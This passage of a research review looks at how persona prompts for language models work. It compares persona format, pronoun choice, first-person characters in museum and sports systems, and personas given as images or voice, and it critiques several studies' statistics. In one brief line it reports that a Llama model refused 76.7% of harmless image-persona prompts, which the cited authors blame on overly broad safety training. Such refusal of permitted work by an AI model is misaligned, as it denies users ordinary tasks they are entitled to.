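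The measures may also explain some of the disagreement. PersonaGym's judges gave high marks to the Australian lawyer who said "G'day, Your Honor", so they might also reward a Ms. Garcia who talks constantly about her vibrant heritage. Jun and colleagues' scores might not show it if prose made their characters more stereotypical than fields did.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested the amount of information in a persona and its layout. They used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and changes at their organisation. Language models then played 100 of these employees and answered the same questions. The full persona listed details such as age, education, job level and years with the employer. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the models' answers resembled the real data, including how answers to different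 questions were related.

Across 37 models, giving the full persona instead of none raised the average score by 0.18, to 0.70. Age and gender alone raised it to 0.67, but adding job level and education lowered it to 0.61, so more information did not always help.

Writing the persona as a paragraph instead of a list typically changed the score by 0.05 in either direction, and by 0.20 at most. The paragraph version also left out two details about changes at work, so layout may not account for all of this difference. The model rankings under the two layouts had a correlation of only 0.51, so someone choosing among several models could easily pick a different one depending on which layout they tested.

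In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) used more information about each person and found no significant benefit from changing its format. They gave three models 65 survey answers from each of 522 Koreans, either as answers or as a life story. The models then predicted whether each person would go to a concert or an exhibition and how much that person would pay. The models were poor at predicting individuals, so this is weak evidence that format makes no difference. It does suggest that turning survey answers into a story isn't an easy way to improve predictions.

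Together, these results make it likely that format matters most when the persona is short, but they don't prove it, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. A better test would shorten the same 600-word profiles in steps to a single sentence and compare layouts at each length. Until someone does this, a researcher using a one-line persona would be wise to try several wordings and report how much the results change.

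### "You are", "Think of" and "I am"

Persona prompts can also use either the second person ("You are a Hispanic woman") or the third (asking how a Hispanic woman would answer). In the experiments by Lutz and colleagues, this choice alone made little difference. Compared with the direct, second-person format, the third-person format significantly increased marked words in one model and reduced them in another. The effects on survey match were also small and inconsistent.

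Kovač and colleagues had found something similar with 16 older models. They told each model to answer a questionnaire as someone with particular values or personality traits. Some prompts began "You are a person", while others introduced the text as answers from such a person. To measure how closely the model followed the persona, they subtracted the average score for the other traits from the average for the intended ones.

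Neither second-person nor third-person wording was better across all the models and questionnaires. On a test of personal values, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 with a persona written in the second person and 0.56 with one in the third. On a personality test, the June version scored 0.33 with the second person and 0.40 with the third.

Few researchers have tested personas written in the first person. Lutz and colleagues found four papers with prompts such as "I am a Hispanic woman", but left this format out because it suits models that have not been through post-training. In their interview format, the interviewee says in the first person that she is Hispanic, which might be part of why this format works better than the others. But an interview also adds questions and a second speaker, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Testing a prompt that simply began "I am"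 would have helped to separate them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks*, report a much larger benefit from a third-person perspective, but they mean something different by it. They gave four models 12 tasks that depend on interpretation, such as recognising sarcasm or deciding whether someone supports a politician. A model could answer directly, answer in a role such as an expert, or take what they call the third-person perspective, in which it writes a discussion between several characters and draws a conclusion from it.

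GPT-4 scored 71.8 on average when it answered directly, 72.8 when it reasoned step by step without a role, 73.0 when it played a role and 78.2 when it wrote a discussion first. Playing a role therefore added almost nothing over step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3 8B also did best with a discussion, and it scored slightly lower when playing a role than when reasoning step by step.

Wang and colleagues got the best average results by having the model estimate how likely each approach was to give the right answer, then use the one with the highest estimate. This raised GPT-4's average to 80.8. The estimates were useful, since GPT-3.5's average fell from 77.9 to 60.9 when it had to use the approach it had rated lowest.

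These scores measure how often a model gave the answer a dataset counts as correct, not whether it played a role convincingly or answered as a particular person would. The model also read several lines of argument in the discussion before it answered, which a prompt like "Think of a Hispanic woman" does not provide.

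## First-person and third-person characters

A prompt that describes a character in the third person can still produce a character who says "I", and the audience sees only what the character says. A museum guide might tell visitors that the ambassador in a painting is wearing a fur cloak, or the ambassador might tell them, "I am wearing a fur cloak." Designers often expect people to be more engaged when the ambassador speaks, and they tend to cite research on how people read fiction in support.

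### The same story with different pronouns

The best test is to give people the same story with different pronouns. In *Taking Perspective*, Hartung, Burke and colleagues (2016) used eight Dutch short stories, half originally in the first person and half in the third. They made a second version of each by changing the pronouns and verbs. Both versions kept to what the main character saw and thought. The 52 readers each read four stories in the first person and four in the third, and answered questions about immersion on a scale from 1 to 7.

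The first-person versions scored 0.16 points higher. Readers felt slightly more transported into the story and pictured it slightly more vividly, but they were not significantly more engaged with the character's emotions and did not rate the stories significantly higher. But their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, had a few more peaks during third-person stories. Readers rated the author's own version of a story 0.33 points out of 10 higher than the altered one. This may be because authors choose the pronoun that suits a story, or because the rewriting made the stories slightly worse.

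*Getting lost in a story* (Samur, Tops and colleagues, 2020) found larger differences. In an online study, 541 Americans each read one of 14 stories, and engagement averaged 4.50 out of 7 for first-person stories and 4.26 for third-person ones. In a laboratory study at a Dutch university, 55 participants read two stories of each kind, and engagement averaged 4.18 for first-person stories and 3.33 for third-person ones.

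That gap of 0.85 is about five times the one in the 2016 experiment, which used a similar questionnaire. But Samur and colleagues compared different stories. They matched the laboratory stories for length, complexity and emotional arousal, but used only two of each kind, so one gripping story could account for much of the gap. The online data came from an earlier project that had not randomly assigned people to a perspective.

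Later experiments that changed only the pronouns give less reason to expect a benefit. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) had about 1,840 people each read one of four stories written to work with either pronoun. The general gain in immersion did not reappear. Readers of the first-person versions reported more emotional engagement, but that measure had shown no significant difference in 2016. A single dependable effect of "I" should have appeared in the same part of the questionnaire both times.

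Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *First- or Third-Person*, used a novella by Arthur Schnitzler about a man whose married lover falls ill and dies. They made a first-person version by changing "he" to "I", then gave each of 208 people either the original or the changed version, as a book or an audiobook. The change had no significant effect on empathy, identification or the sense of dealing with the character as if he were a real person. Sympathy, for example, averaged 4.97 out of 7 in the first person and 4.84 in the third. They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, and concluded that any effect of the pronoun would be small at best.

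Tohidi (2026), in *The Moderating Role of Alexithymia*, had 119 people read Chekhov's story *Misery* in either the first or the third person. Tohidi chose readers who were either very good or very poor at identifying their own feelings. The first-person version scored slightly higher, but not significantly, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the two. Samur and colleagues had found that first-person narration helped only readers with livelier emotions and imaginations, but Tohidi found no sign that its effect depended on the reader in this way.

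Ahrens-Schwabe and colleagues suggest that Schnitzler reveals the man's thoughts so fully that the choice of pronoun adds little. They quote the critic Wayne Booth, who in 1961 called the choice between first and third person "perhaps the most overworked distinction".

Readers also don't always put themselves in the place of an "I". In an experiment described in *Tracking your emotions*, readers took an outsider's view of a first-person character once the text gave more details about that character. Users might well take the same view of a role-playing agent that says "I", since a persona consists largely of details like being a 35-year-old chef from Paris.

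A conversation could still differ from a story because a user can question the character and get an answer, which a novel's reader can't do with the narrator.

### Three ways to talk to a painting

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Mode*, tested perspective in conversation using EyeSee, a system that lets people select part of a painting and ask about it. In narrator mode, a third-person guide answers. In artist mode, the painter answers in the first person. In what they call in-situ mode, the selected part of the painting answers as itself, whether it is a person or an object such as a basket.

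All three kinds of character drew on the same information. GPT-4o first described each painting by answering three questions, including what was going on in it and what more could be found. When a participant selected an object, the system found the relevant statements in this description and rewrote them from the character's point of view.

The 24 participants were all interested in art, and 11 described it as their profession. Each participant used all three modes, with a different painting in each. The paintings were Hans Holbein's *The Ambassadors*, Albert Gleizes's Cubist *Football Players*, and a medical clinic scene from Zhang Zeduan's *Along the River During the Qingming Festival*. The researchers varied the order of the modes and which painting went with which mode.

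In the narrative session, participants explored two people and two objects in each painting while thinking aloud. They could ask for a description, an analysis, an interpretation or a judgement, or type their own question. In the recommendation session, the same character suggested four other paintings and explained why. After each session, participants rated how believable, consistent, relatable and stereotypical the characters were.

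| | Narrator | Artist | Person or object in the painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time in the narrative session | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Questions participants typed themselves, in total | 30 | 20 | 88 |
| Replies liked | 59% | 50% | 65% |
| Replies disliked | 32% | 24% | 22% |
| Aesthetic appeal (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.63 | 4.17 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Learning (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 3.52 | 4.33 |
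| Believability in the recommendation session | 4.79 | 3.67 | 5.75 |

Three quarters of the participants named the in-situ characters as the most engaging. On average, participants typed nearly four questions to these characters and fewer than one to the artist. One participant asked the football what sound it could make. The extra questions partly explain the longer sessions, so session length and question count are not independent signs of interest.

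Several participants said the in-situ characters appealed to their senses or emotions. A patient in Zhang's painting described waiting nervously for the doctor, which reminded one participant of hospital visits. The same participant was amused by a carrying pole that said it quietly bore the weight of the herbs.

The in-situ characters did clearly better than the narrator in Li and colleagues' study, but speaking in the first person doesn't explain this on its own. The artist also says "I", and 87.5% of participants named it the least engaging of the three. It did better than the narrator on aesthetic appeal, but participants thought they learned less from it and believed it less.

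### Why people doubted the artist

Li and colleagues think participants expected more from an artist and were less willing to forgive mistakes. Nine participants wanted more detail from the artist. When Holbein described two elegantly dressed noblemen, one participant objected that anybody could see that and asked why he had painted them. Eight noticed inaccuracies, and six thought the artist's language didn't fit his period. For example, Zhang Zeduan mentioned the "ancient architecture" in his painting, but a participant pointed out that the buildings would have been contemporary to someone living in the Northern Song dynasty.

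A basket in Zhang's painting, one of the in-situ characters, made almost the same mistake when it recalled arriving at "this ancient clinic", which would not have been ancient to the basket. The participant liked that answer and praised the basket for hearing, seeing and smelling things. Another basket talked about a "medicinal supply chain", and a different participant enjoyed the modern phrase because it made the basket seem like a time traveller. These are only a few reactions from different people, but they support the idea that participants held a famous painter to a stricter standard than a basket.

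The ratings of individual replies fit this explanation less well. People disliked fewer of the artist's replies than the narrator's (24% compared with 32%), though one would expect the reverse if they had been especially intolerant of his mistakes. They also gave the artist many more neutral ratings (26% compared with 9%). Seven participants complained of repetition, particularly from the artist, so boredom may have mattered as much as distrust.

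The design also put the artist at a disadvantage. Participants most wanted to learn things like how and why he had made the picture, but his knowledge came from a description of it, so the system had no particular source for those answers. A guide could give a good tour with the same information.

Participants also had to request a judgement of two of the four objects in each painting, so the artist had to review his own work. Gleizes replied, "I believe my work is very successful", and a participant said that this was for viewers to decide. Five people found the artist's judgements too subjective, whereas a character who is an object in the painting, such as a basket, can praise the painting without seeming vain.

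This difference in content could matter. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to combine residents' comments about school boundaries into first-person stories. In an experiment, stories that focused on experiences earned more respect and trust than stories full of opinions. The patient in Zhang's painting described an experience, while Gleizes gave an opinion of his own painting. Gleizes might have seemed more believable if he had talked about mixing paint or arguing with a patron.

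Li and colleagues recommend using the first person sparingly for authority figures. Their experiment did not test whether this would help, because it included no artist described in the third person. Visitors learn no more from "Holbein painted two elegantly dressed noblemen" than from "I painted two elegantly dressed noblemen". The results make it plausible that a character who claims expertise has to meet a higher standard, but the researchers did not vary that claim on its own. They could have done so by attributing the same answers to Holbein, an art student or a museum guide.

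It might be more useful to have the artist say something only he would know. Gleizes published a book on Cubism with Jean Metzinger in 1912, so a developer could have his character draw on the arguments in it. Almost nothing is known about Zhang Zeduan's life, so a character who explained Zhang's motives would have to make them up. That might make the character more believable, but visitors would have no reason to trust the explanation.

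### What changed besides the pronoun

The characters in EyeSee differed in several ways at once. An artist and a basket can both say "I" but have different standpoints. *Points of View and Readers' Immersion in Translation* distinguishes a first-person speaker who experiences events from within from one who looks back on them from outside. The patient in the clinic is waiting for a diagnosis. Zhang is commenting on a finished painting, so in this respect he is closer to the narrator than to the patient.

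Their identities also differ, since visitors may already know something about Holbein, a historical person, but hardly anyone has expectations about a particular basket. Novelty could also explain part of the result, because most people have heard a museum guide but few have talked with an object. In the narrative session, participants found the in-situ characters less stereotypical, and Li and colleagues say that unexpected information encouraged participants to ask more questions. The experiment lasted about 90 minutes per person, so it can't show whether talking objects stay interesting over repeated visits.

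Researchers could test the effect of the pronoun alone by keeping the basket's point of view but telling its story in the third person: "The basket stood outside the clinic. It could smell the herbs." They could also have a guide speak in the first person: "I always look at the fur cloak first." If people found the basket just as engaging in the third person, its success would come more from its place in the scene than from the word "I". The small effects in the reading experiments make this quite likely.

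It is also unclear what participants meant when they rated a talking basket as believable, since they can't have thought that it really smelled herbs. One participant considered the in-situ characters less credible and less objective than the narrator, and three said that bullet points in the replies made them seem less authentic.

People who had enjoyed the earlier conversation and felt they had learned from it gave higher believability ratings for the recommendation session. Some of them may therefore have been judging whether the recommendations were reliable rather than whether the character was convincing.

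The reported statistics raise further doubts. Li and colleagues give their test results as F(2,51). The 2 is the number of modes minus one, and the 51 depends on how many ratings they analysed and how they treated them. With 24 people and three modes, there should be 72 ratings. The second number should then be 46 for a standard test that accounts for each person having rated all three modes, or 69 for one that treats every rating as coming from a different person. A value of 51 would fit 54 independent ratings, which 18 people would produce, but the paper doesn't mention any dropouts.

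The paper has other inconsistencies. The participants included 11 undergraduates according to the text, but five according to the table. One participant's quoted comments show that they discussed the football painting in both artist and in-situ modes, although each mode was supposed to have a different painting.

The largest difference was in believability, where the in-situ characters scored 2.1 points higher than the artist. Individual ratings in each mode typically differed from the average by a little over 1 point, so even with only 18 participants, a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two modes were equally believable. The narrator's lead of 1.1 points over the artist is less certain. All the participants were art enthusiasts, and casual visitors might not have noticed Zhang's "ancient architecture".

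### Basketball players who explain themselves

Fans in another small study also enjoyed first-person characters, but didn't always choose them. *Sportify* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that identifies players' actions in basketball videos and uses a language model to explain the tactics. In the third-person version, the commentary describes Draymond Green cutting towards the basket to disturb the defence. In the first-person version, Green asks Stephen Curry, "See that gap opening at the top of the key?", and Curry replies.

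Thirteen fans tried both versions, along with a third-person text that had no graphics. Twelve found the first-person version more fun than the third-person one, and 11 found it more engaging. Seven felt more in control in third person. When they could explore a game freely, seven chose first person and six chose third.

The fans also had to put the actions from each clip in order, and 12 of them gave usable results. They got 25 of 36 sequences right with the players' first-person dialogue and 26 of 36 with each form of commentary. They spent about 86 seconds watching clips with the dialogue and about 69 seconds with either form of commentary, so the dialogue held their attention for longer but didn't improve their understanding.

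The formats again differed in more than the pronoun. The commentary appeared in a fixed box, while the players talked to each other in speech bubbles that followed them around the court. Six fans praised having the text near the players, and some said that controlling the conversation felt like playing a video game. Third-person captions in a comic-strip layout might have been almost as much fun.

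One fan's reaction resembles the complaints about Holbein and Zhang. This fan, a former university player, said the dialogue was unrealistic and didn't reflect what players think during a game. Other fans liked it because it seemed to reveal the players' intentions. The system worked out the tactics from the players' movements and had no record of their thoughts. The former player was probably better able than the others to notice that the thoughts were invented, and someone with less experience might easily have taken them for insight.

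### A storyteller that changes the pronoun

*Narrative Variations in a Virtual Storyteller* (Lukin and Walker, 2017) describes an earlier system that came closer to changing only the pronoun. The system stored a story as a network of events and characters, then used grammatical rules to turn the network into sentences. To switch to the first person, it marked one character as the speaker, and the rules supplied "I" and "myself" where needed.

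In one experiment, people read a summary of a blog post by a teacher whose underslip had fallen down in class. They then rated different versions of sentences from the story. The plain first-person version scored 3.00 for engagement, compared with 1.93 for the plain third-person version. This difference was much bigger than in the experiments with published fiction.

The low score may be due more to awkward wording than to the third person itself. The system's third-person retelling of another blog post begins, "The narrator placed the bowl on the deck", where most writers would use a name or "she". The sentences about the teacher probably also called her "the narrator", since one reader complained about the text "saying the narrator did it".

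The personality the system gave the teacher had a smaller effect. An outgoing first-person version, which could include exclamations and swearing, scored 3.27, while a shy one with hesitations scored 2.73. The teacher's own sentences, also in the first person, scored 3.98, which was 0.98 points higher than the system's plain first-person version. That gap was almost as large as the one between the plain first-person version and the third-person one.

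## Personas given to the model as text or as images

The talking basket in EyeSee was part of a painting, but its lines came from a written description of that painting. Many language models now accept pictures, so a developer could instead show the model a photograph of a chef and tell it to answer as that person. Persona modality here means the medium in which the model receives the persona, since users might see only typed replies in either case.

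A photograph of a chef can include details that few people would think to write down, such as how worn the knives are. But it rarely shows whether the chef is 35 or 40, or whether the kitchen is in Paris or Lyon.

### Forty people in four versions

*A Thousand Words or An Image* (Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar, 2025) compared text and images using 40 personas. Each began as one line giving an age, gender, occupation and city, such as "A 35-year-old male chef from Paris". The researchers chose these attributes because a picture can show them. The face suggests age and gender, the clothes suggest the job, and the background suggests the city.

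GPT-4o mini first expanded each line into a fuller description, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL turned that description into a picture. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new description from the picture, covering the person's mood, clothes, tools, workplace and connection to the area. The sample description in its instructions, of a construction worker in Sydney, is roughly 120 words long.

This gave four versions of each persona:

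- text: the new description, without the picture
- image: the picture alone
- captioned image: the picture, with the original line supplied separately as text
- lettered image: the picture, with the original line printed on a white background at the bottom

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama 3.2 models and Pixtral 12B then answered 60 questions as each persona, so each model gave 2,400 answers per version. Twenty questions were about age, 20 about location and 20 about occupation. The researchers left out gender because judging those answers would have depended on stereotypes. Half of the questions asked for facts directly, such as the most visited tourist attraction in the area, and half described a situation.

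In one situation, the character has to choose music from his final school years for a reunion. Given the persona as a picture, a model playing the Paris chef listed Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit" (1991) and hits by Britney Spears and the Spice Girls. Given the persona as text, it chose OutKast's "Hey Ya!" (2003) and Usher's "Yeah!" (2004). A man who was 35 when the researchers ran the test would have left school in about 2007, so the songs in the text answer are closer than the Nirvana song, but none of the songs the paper shows is French.

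### What the judges scored and chose

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers on four of PersonaGym's criteria, leaving out toxicity. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the original one-line persona. These are the average scores for persona consistency:

| Model | Text | Image | Captioned image | Lettered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.44 | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.98 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.58 |
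| Pixtral 12B | 2.38 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.79 | 1.90 | 2.16 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.99 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 1.43 |

The two Llama models did best with text, while the other three did best with the lettered image. For Pixtral, even the picture alone worked better than the text.

Text had a steadier advantage in linguistic habits, scoring highest with all five models. GPT-4o scored 2.07 with text and between 1.51 and 1.61 with the other versions. The paper reports an advantage of at least 0.2 in every model, but Pixtral's was only 0.14. These scores are low, so none of the versions made the models sound much like their personas.

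The larger Llama refused 76.7% of prompts with a visual persona, so its results are weak evidence of how well it understands pictures. Broomfield and colleagues attribute the refusals to overly broad safety training. The other models rarely refused.

The researchers also had GPT-4o choose between the text answer and the image answer to the same question, excluding the Llama model that kept refusing. Text won 97.96% of these comparisons for the smaller Llama, 99.25% for Pixtral, 99.92% for GPT-4o mini and 99.96% for GPT-4o, or all but one in 2,400. In comparisons of all four versions, text won at least 94% of the time with every model.

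### Why the near-perfect wins are doubtful

These choices conflict with the same judge's scores. GPT-4o scored Pixtral's answers higher with the image persona than with the text persona on three of the four criteria, including consistency (1.90 against 1.47), yet it picked the text answer in more than 99% of direct comparisons. GPT-4o mini's answers with lettered images also outscored its text answers on three criteria, but won only 0.33% of the four-way comparisons.

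Length is one likely reason, since model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Broomfield and colleagues report the average number of different words in an answer, and a ratio that divides this number by the square root of the answer's length. Together these give a rough estimate of length:

length ≈ (different words / ratio)²

GPT-4o's answers work out to about 300 words with a text persona, (186.3 / 10.71)², and about 210 words with an image, (137.1 / 9.45)². Much of the richer vocabulary that the paper reports for the text answers comes from this extra length. On a measure designed to depend less on length, GPT-4o scored 141 with text and 136 with an image, while GPT-4o mini and Pixtral scored slightly higher with an image.

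Position bias may also have played a part. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers varied the order of the answers.

Human ratings were consistent with the judge's choices but showed a much weaker preference. People rated some of GPT-4o's answers from 1 (not aligned with the persona) to 4 (fully aligned). Text averaged 3.25, the lettered image 2.84, and the other two versions 2.71 and 2.75. The paper gives the number of raters as nine in the main text and eight in the appendix. If nine people each rated ten answers, spread evenly over the four versions, each average comes from about 22 ratings. Individual ratings varied by about a point, so the 0.41 gap between text and the lettered image could easily be due to chance.

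The paper is also unclear about what scale the model judges used. It describes a five-point scale in one place and a scale of 1 to 4 in another, but individual judges' averages range from 0.31 to 4.69. The scale probably included 0, because the smaller Llama averaged 0.61 on one criterion even though it rarely refused.

The two judges also gave very different scores. GPT-4o gave GPT-4o mini's text answers 1.95 for consistency, and Gemini gave them 4.01. The text and image averages in the table are nearly equal (2.98 and 2.97), but GPT-4o scored the image answers slightly higher and Gemini scored the text answers slightly higher.

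### Medium, detail or reading the picture

The text version was a long description, while the captioned and lettered images contained only one line of words. More detail gives a character more to talk about in any medium. The study did not test the one-line persona as plain text without a picture, which would have helped separate the effect of detail from the effect of the medium. Another option would be to vary the length of the description. *MMPB* (2025), a test of personalization, has a model describe a person from five photographs in three keywords, in one sentence or in a paragraph. Comparing pictures with descriptions of these lengths could show how long a description must be to work as well as a picture.

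The long description was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o mini could include only what it inferred from the picture, so it might write "late 30s" instead of the exact age. The judges compared the answers with the original line, which gave the exact age and city. The lettered image contained that line, which may be why it did so well on consistency.

This doesn't explain why the captioned image did worse. Both versions used the same picture and the same line, but GPT-4o scored 3.20 with the words outside the picture and 3.91 with the words inside it. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to attend to writing in images. Whatever the reason, models seem to take a persona from an image well when the image includes words, which is evidence against the idea that they cannot do so.

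Models also often follow the text when it conflicts with an image. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* tested models with images and texts that deliberately pointed to different answers, and found that most models clearly favoured one source, often the text. If a developer combines a photograph of an old chef with a profile of a young one, the model will probably play the young chef.

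An image persona can fail for several reasons. The personas include police officers from London and New York. If the generated picture shows an officer on an ordinary street, no model could tell which city she works in. If it shows Big Ben and the model misses it, the model has misread the picture. If the model recognises London but recommends the New York subway, it has read the picture correctly but not used it in the role. Asking each model for the person's age and location would have distinguished these cases.

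GPT-4o mini provides some indirect evidence because it wrote the text versions from the pictures, so it could evidently describe them. Its average consistency scores were almost the same with text and image, and its scores for doing what one would expect of the character were close (3.25 and 3.19). Text still helped it sound more like the character (1.81 against 1.48). For this model, text seems to have improved how closely it matched the character's voice more than how well it kept to the facts about the character.

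The study shows that long descriptions usually worked better than generated pictures for some models from 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about text and images in general.

### Whether newer models see better

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. Every group of questions started from one that some model had already got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use.

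Misidentifying an object, a person or a role was a common mistake in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning. This mistake would be serious for a persona given as an image, because every later answer could depend on it. The best current models would probably recognise a chef in a kitchen, but a persona that depends on a uniform badge or a small landmark is safer described in text.

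### Avatars that bargain

A picture can change what a model does. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated 5,185 fantasy characters and gave them to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku as personas. Both models first rated how aggressive each character looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings correlated strongly with the average ratings of ten people (0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude). Weapons, visible teeth and black clothes raised the ratings, while smiles lowered them.

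The models then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. For each extra point of aggressiveness, GPT-4o claimed $0.86 more for itself and Claude $1.66 more. Across the whole scale, that comes to about $5 for GPT-4o and $10 for Claude, compared with average claims of about $63.

In a second experiment, both players were models and saw each other's avatars. GPT-4o claimed $68.90 when it had one of the most aggressive avatars and its opponent had one of the mildest, but only $51.77 when the avatars were swapped. Claude's offers depended only on its own avatar, unless the opponent had just rejected an offer.

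Other results were less like human behaviour. Models with aggressive avatars were more likely to accept an offer of a quarter of the money. Sun and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on people, though that experiment varied the avatars' height, not how aggressive they looked. The researchers suggest that a character who makes unfair offers may find them easier to accept. Models with smiling avatars also accepted more often, although those avatars looked less aggressive, so the models apparently associated smiling with being agreeable.

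These results count against the idea that image personas don't affect models. But a snarling warrior with an axe is much easier to recognize in an image than a 44-year-old cashier from Montreal, and claiming a few more dollars is easier than sounding like her. Sun and colleagues also didn't test a written version of each avatar, such as "You are a snarling warrior with an axe", which might have changed the offers more.

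A photograph of a person usually shows skin colour and clothing, which a written persona can leave out, so it may give the model information the developer doesn't want to use. This doesn't necessarily make image personas more biased. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (2025) found that models judged the same content differently depending on the race of the persona linked to it. Visual cues narrowed these gaps but didn't remove them. One possible reason is that a photograph shows a particular person, whereas a label such as "Black woman" refers only to a group.

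### Characters who talk about pictures

Research on "multimodal role-play" often uses images as something for the character to talk about, rather than as the persona. In *MMRole* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2024), for example, the persona is a written profile. The collection has 85 characters, about 11,000 images and about 14,000 dialogues, most of them in English. Some characters are famous, while others are ordinary people invented by GPT-4. They comment on a picture or discuss it with a user or another character.

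A model judge scores each answer on eight measures, including relevance to the image and consistency of personality, knowledge and tone. It scores a reference answer written by GPT-4 at the same time. The result is a ratio:

score = judge's score for the model / judge's score for the reference

A score above 1 therefore means the judge preferred the model's answer to the reference. Dai and colleagues warn that such a score does not show the model is better than GPT-4, because GPT-4 had to write whole dialogues at once when it produced the references.

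When the researchers removed the pictures, Claude 3 Opus's relevance score fell from 1.01 to 0.33 on single comments, but only from 1.29 to 1.18 in conversations with a user, where earlier turns revealed what the picture showed. This confirms that a character needs to see a picture to comment on it, but the experiment didn't test whether a picture works as a persona.

*Through the Lens of Character* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) used the same test with newer models. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.231 overall, GPT-5 1.163, Gemini 3 Pro 1.123 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B 1.097. Claude 3 Opus had scored 1.157 in the original study. The two studies may not be strictly comparable, but the small spread suggests that the test is poor at showing progress.

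Tang and colleagues argue that the details of a picture can outweigh the character in a model's answers. A botanist in a forest should notice the plants' health and a lumberjack should notice the amount of timber, but a model playing either one uses much the same parts of the picture. Their method keeps only the parts most closely related to the character's profile, then strengthens the character's influence on the answer. It raised Qwen's overall score to 1.173 and its personality score from 1.180 to 1.248. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMRole's dialogues raised the overall score to 1.127 but lowered the personality score to 1.109.

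The method is plausible, but it could narrow a character's attention too much. A lumberjack who overlooked a forest fire because the profile didn't mention fires would not be very convincing.

### A written persona does not change the model's eyesight

In *Persona Lenses*, Shin (2026) measured how much a written persona changes vision-language models' predictions of where a person will look on a web page and for how long. Each of 30 personas had two versions, one passionate about a subject such as sport and one averse to it. With an ordinary prompt, the predicted share of viewing time on the sports section differed between the two versions by 7.6 percentage points for a small Qwen model and by 29.6 points for a model eight times larger.

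When the small model first wrote a note on what this person would look at, the gap widened by 28.8 points, more than the original 22-point difference between the two models. The persona already contained the information, but spelling out its consequences made the model use it. Writing a note also made the models change their gaze for attributes that shouldn't matter, such as an interest in knitting. The same method might help with image personas, if the model described the person in the picture before answering as that person.

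Shin had no recordings of real people who matched the personas, so the larger gap shows that the model treated the two versions differently but not whether it predicted such people's gaze correctly. The notes appeared to make the smaller models' predictions slightly less similar to recordings of other people.

For some personas, altering the image given to the model works better than describing the person in text. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Jiawei Chen, 2026), a prompt describing blurred vision left recognition unchanged in all 14 models tested. Blurring the photograph lowered recognition, as it does for people. The models could estimate how blur affects people when asked, but didn't apply this to their own answers. Personas for people with low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss also never predicted those people's answers better than simple rules based on the same facts.

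This matters for testing websites with simulated users, because a model told that it has low vision may generate convincing complaints about small print while still reading all of it.

### Adding a voice

Some developers also give the model recordings of a character's voice. *OmniCharacter* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) built agents for 20 characters from the video game *Genshin Impact*. Each has a written profile covering personality, relationships and past experiences. The system also turns recordings by the game's voice actors into a list of numbers that represents the speaker, and uses this list to make the replies sound like that character. The user can type or speak.

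The voice has little effect on what the character says. On CharacterEval, the full system averaged 3.221 out of 5, compared with 3.206 for a version trained without audio. Adding audio raised the score for matching the character from 2.928 to 2.941 and lowered the score for conversational ability from 3.522 to 3.516. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement significant for both, but the conversational score went down, and the gain in matching the character is too small for a reader to notice.

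That isn't surprising, because the profile still specifies the personality, while the recordings mainly specify the sound. Five experts rated the spoken replies 8.52 out of 10 for immersion, compared with 4.68 for LLaMA-Omni, another speech model. But LLaMA-Omni has only one general female voice, so it could hardly have sounded like all 20 characters.

*Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) similarly splits the persona between text and images. A written profile describes the character's personality and background, and reference images define how the character looks in the pictures the agent sends.

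To test whether a model can take on a persona from audio alone, researchers would have to give it a recording without a profile and see what character it produced. *Omni-Persona* (2026) comes fairly close. It gives a model some combination of photographs, voice recordings and written details for four people, then asks about one of them, who may be identified only by a face or a voice. The model has to work out who the person is, but it answers as an assistant, not as that person.

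## Personas met as a page, a chat, a voice or a face

Giving a character a voice may change how people respond to the character, even if it hardly changes what the character says. Persona modality can therefore also mean the medium in which people meet a character, regardless of the form in which the model received the persona. For example, a museum could let visitors read a page about Darwin, type questions to him, hear him answer, or watch his face as he speaks.

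The choice of page, chat, voice or face could affect engagement, trust and believability differently. Visitors might talk longer to a speaking Darwin but have less trust in what he tells them about finches. An odd-looking face might also make him less believable.

### Herman the Bug

Long before large language models existed, researchers were testing whether a visible character improves a program. *The Persona Effect* (Lester, Converse and colleagues, 1997) describes a study in which 100 pupils aged about 12 used a program to design plants that could survive in different environments. A talkative animated insect called Herman the Bug flew around the screen and gave advice.

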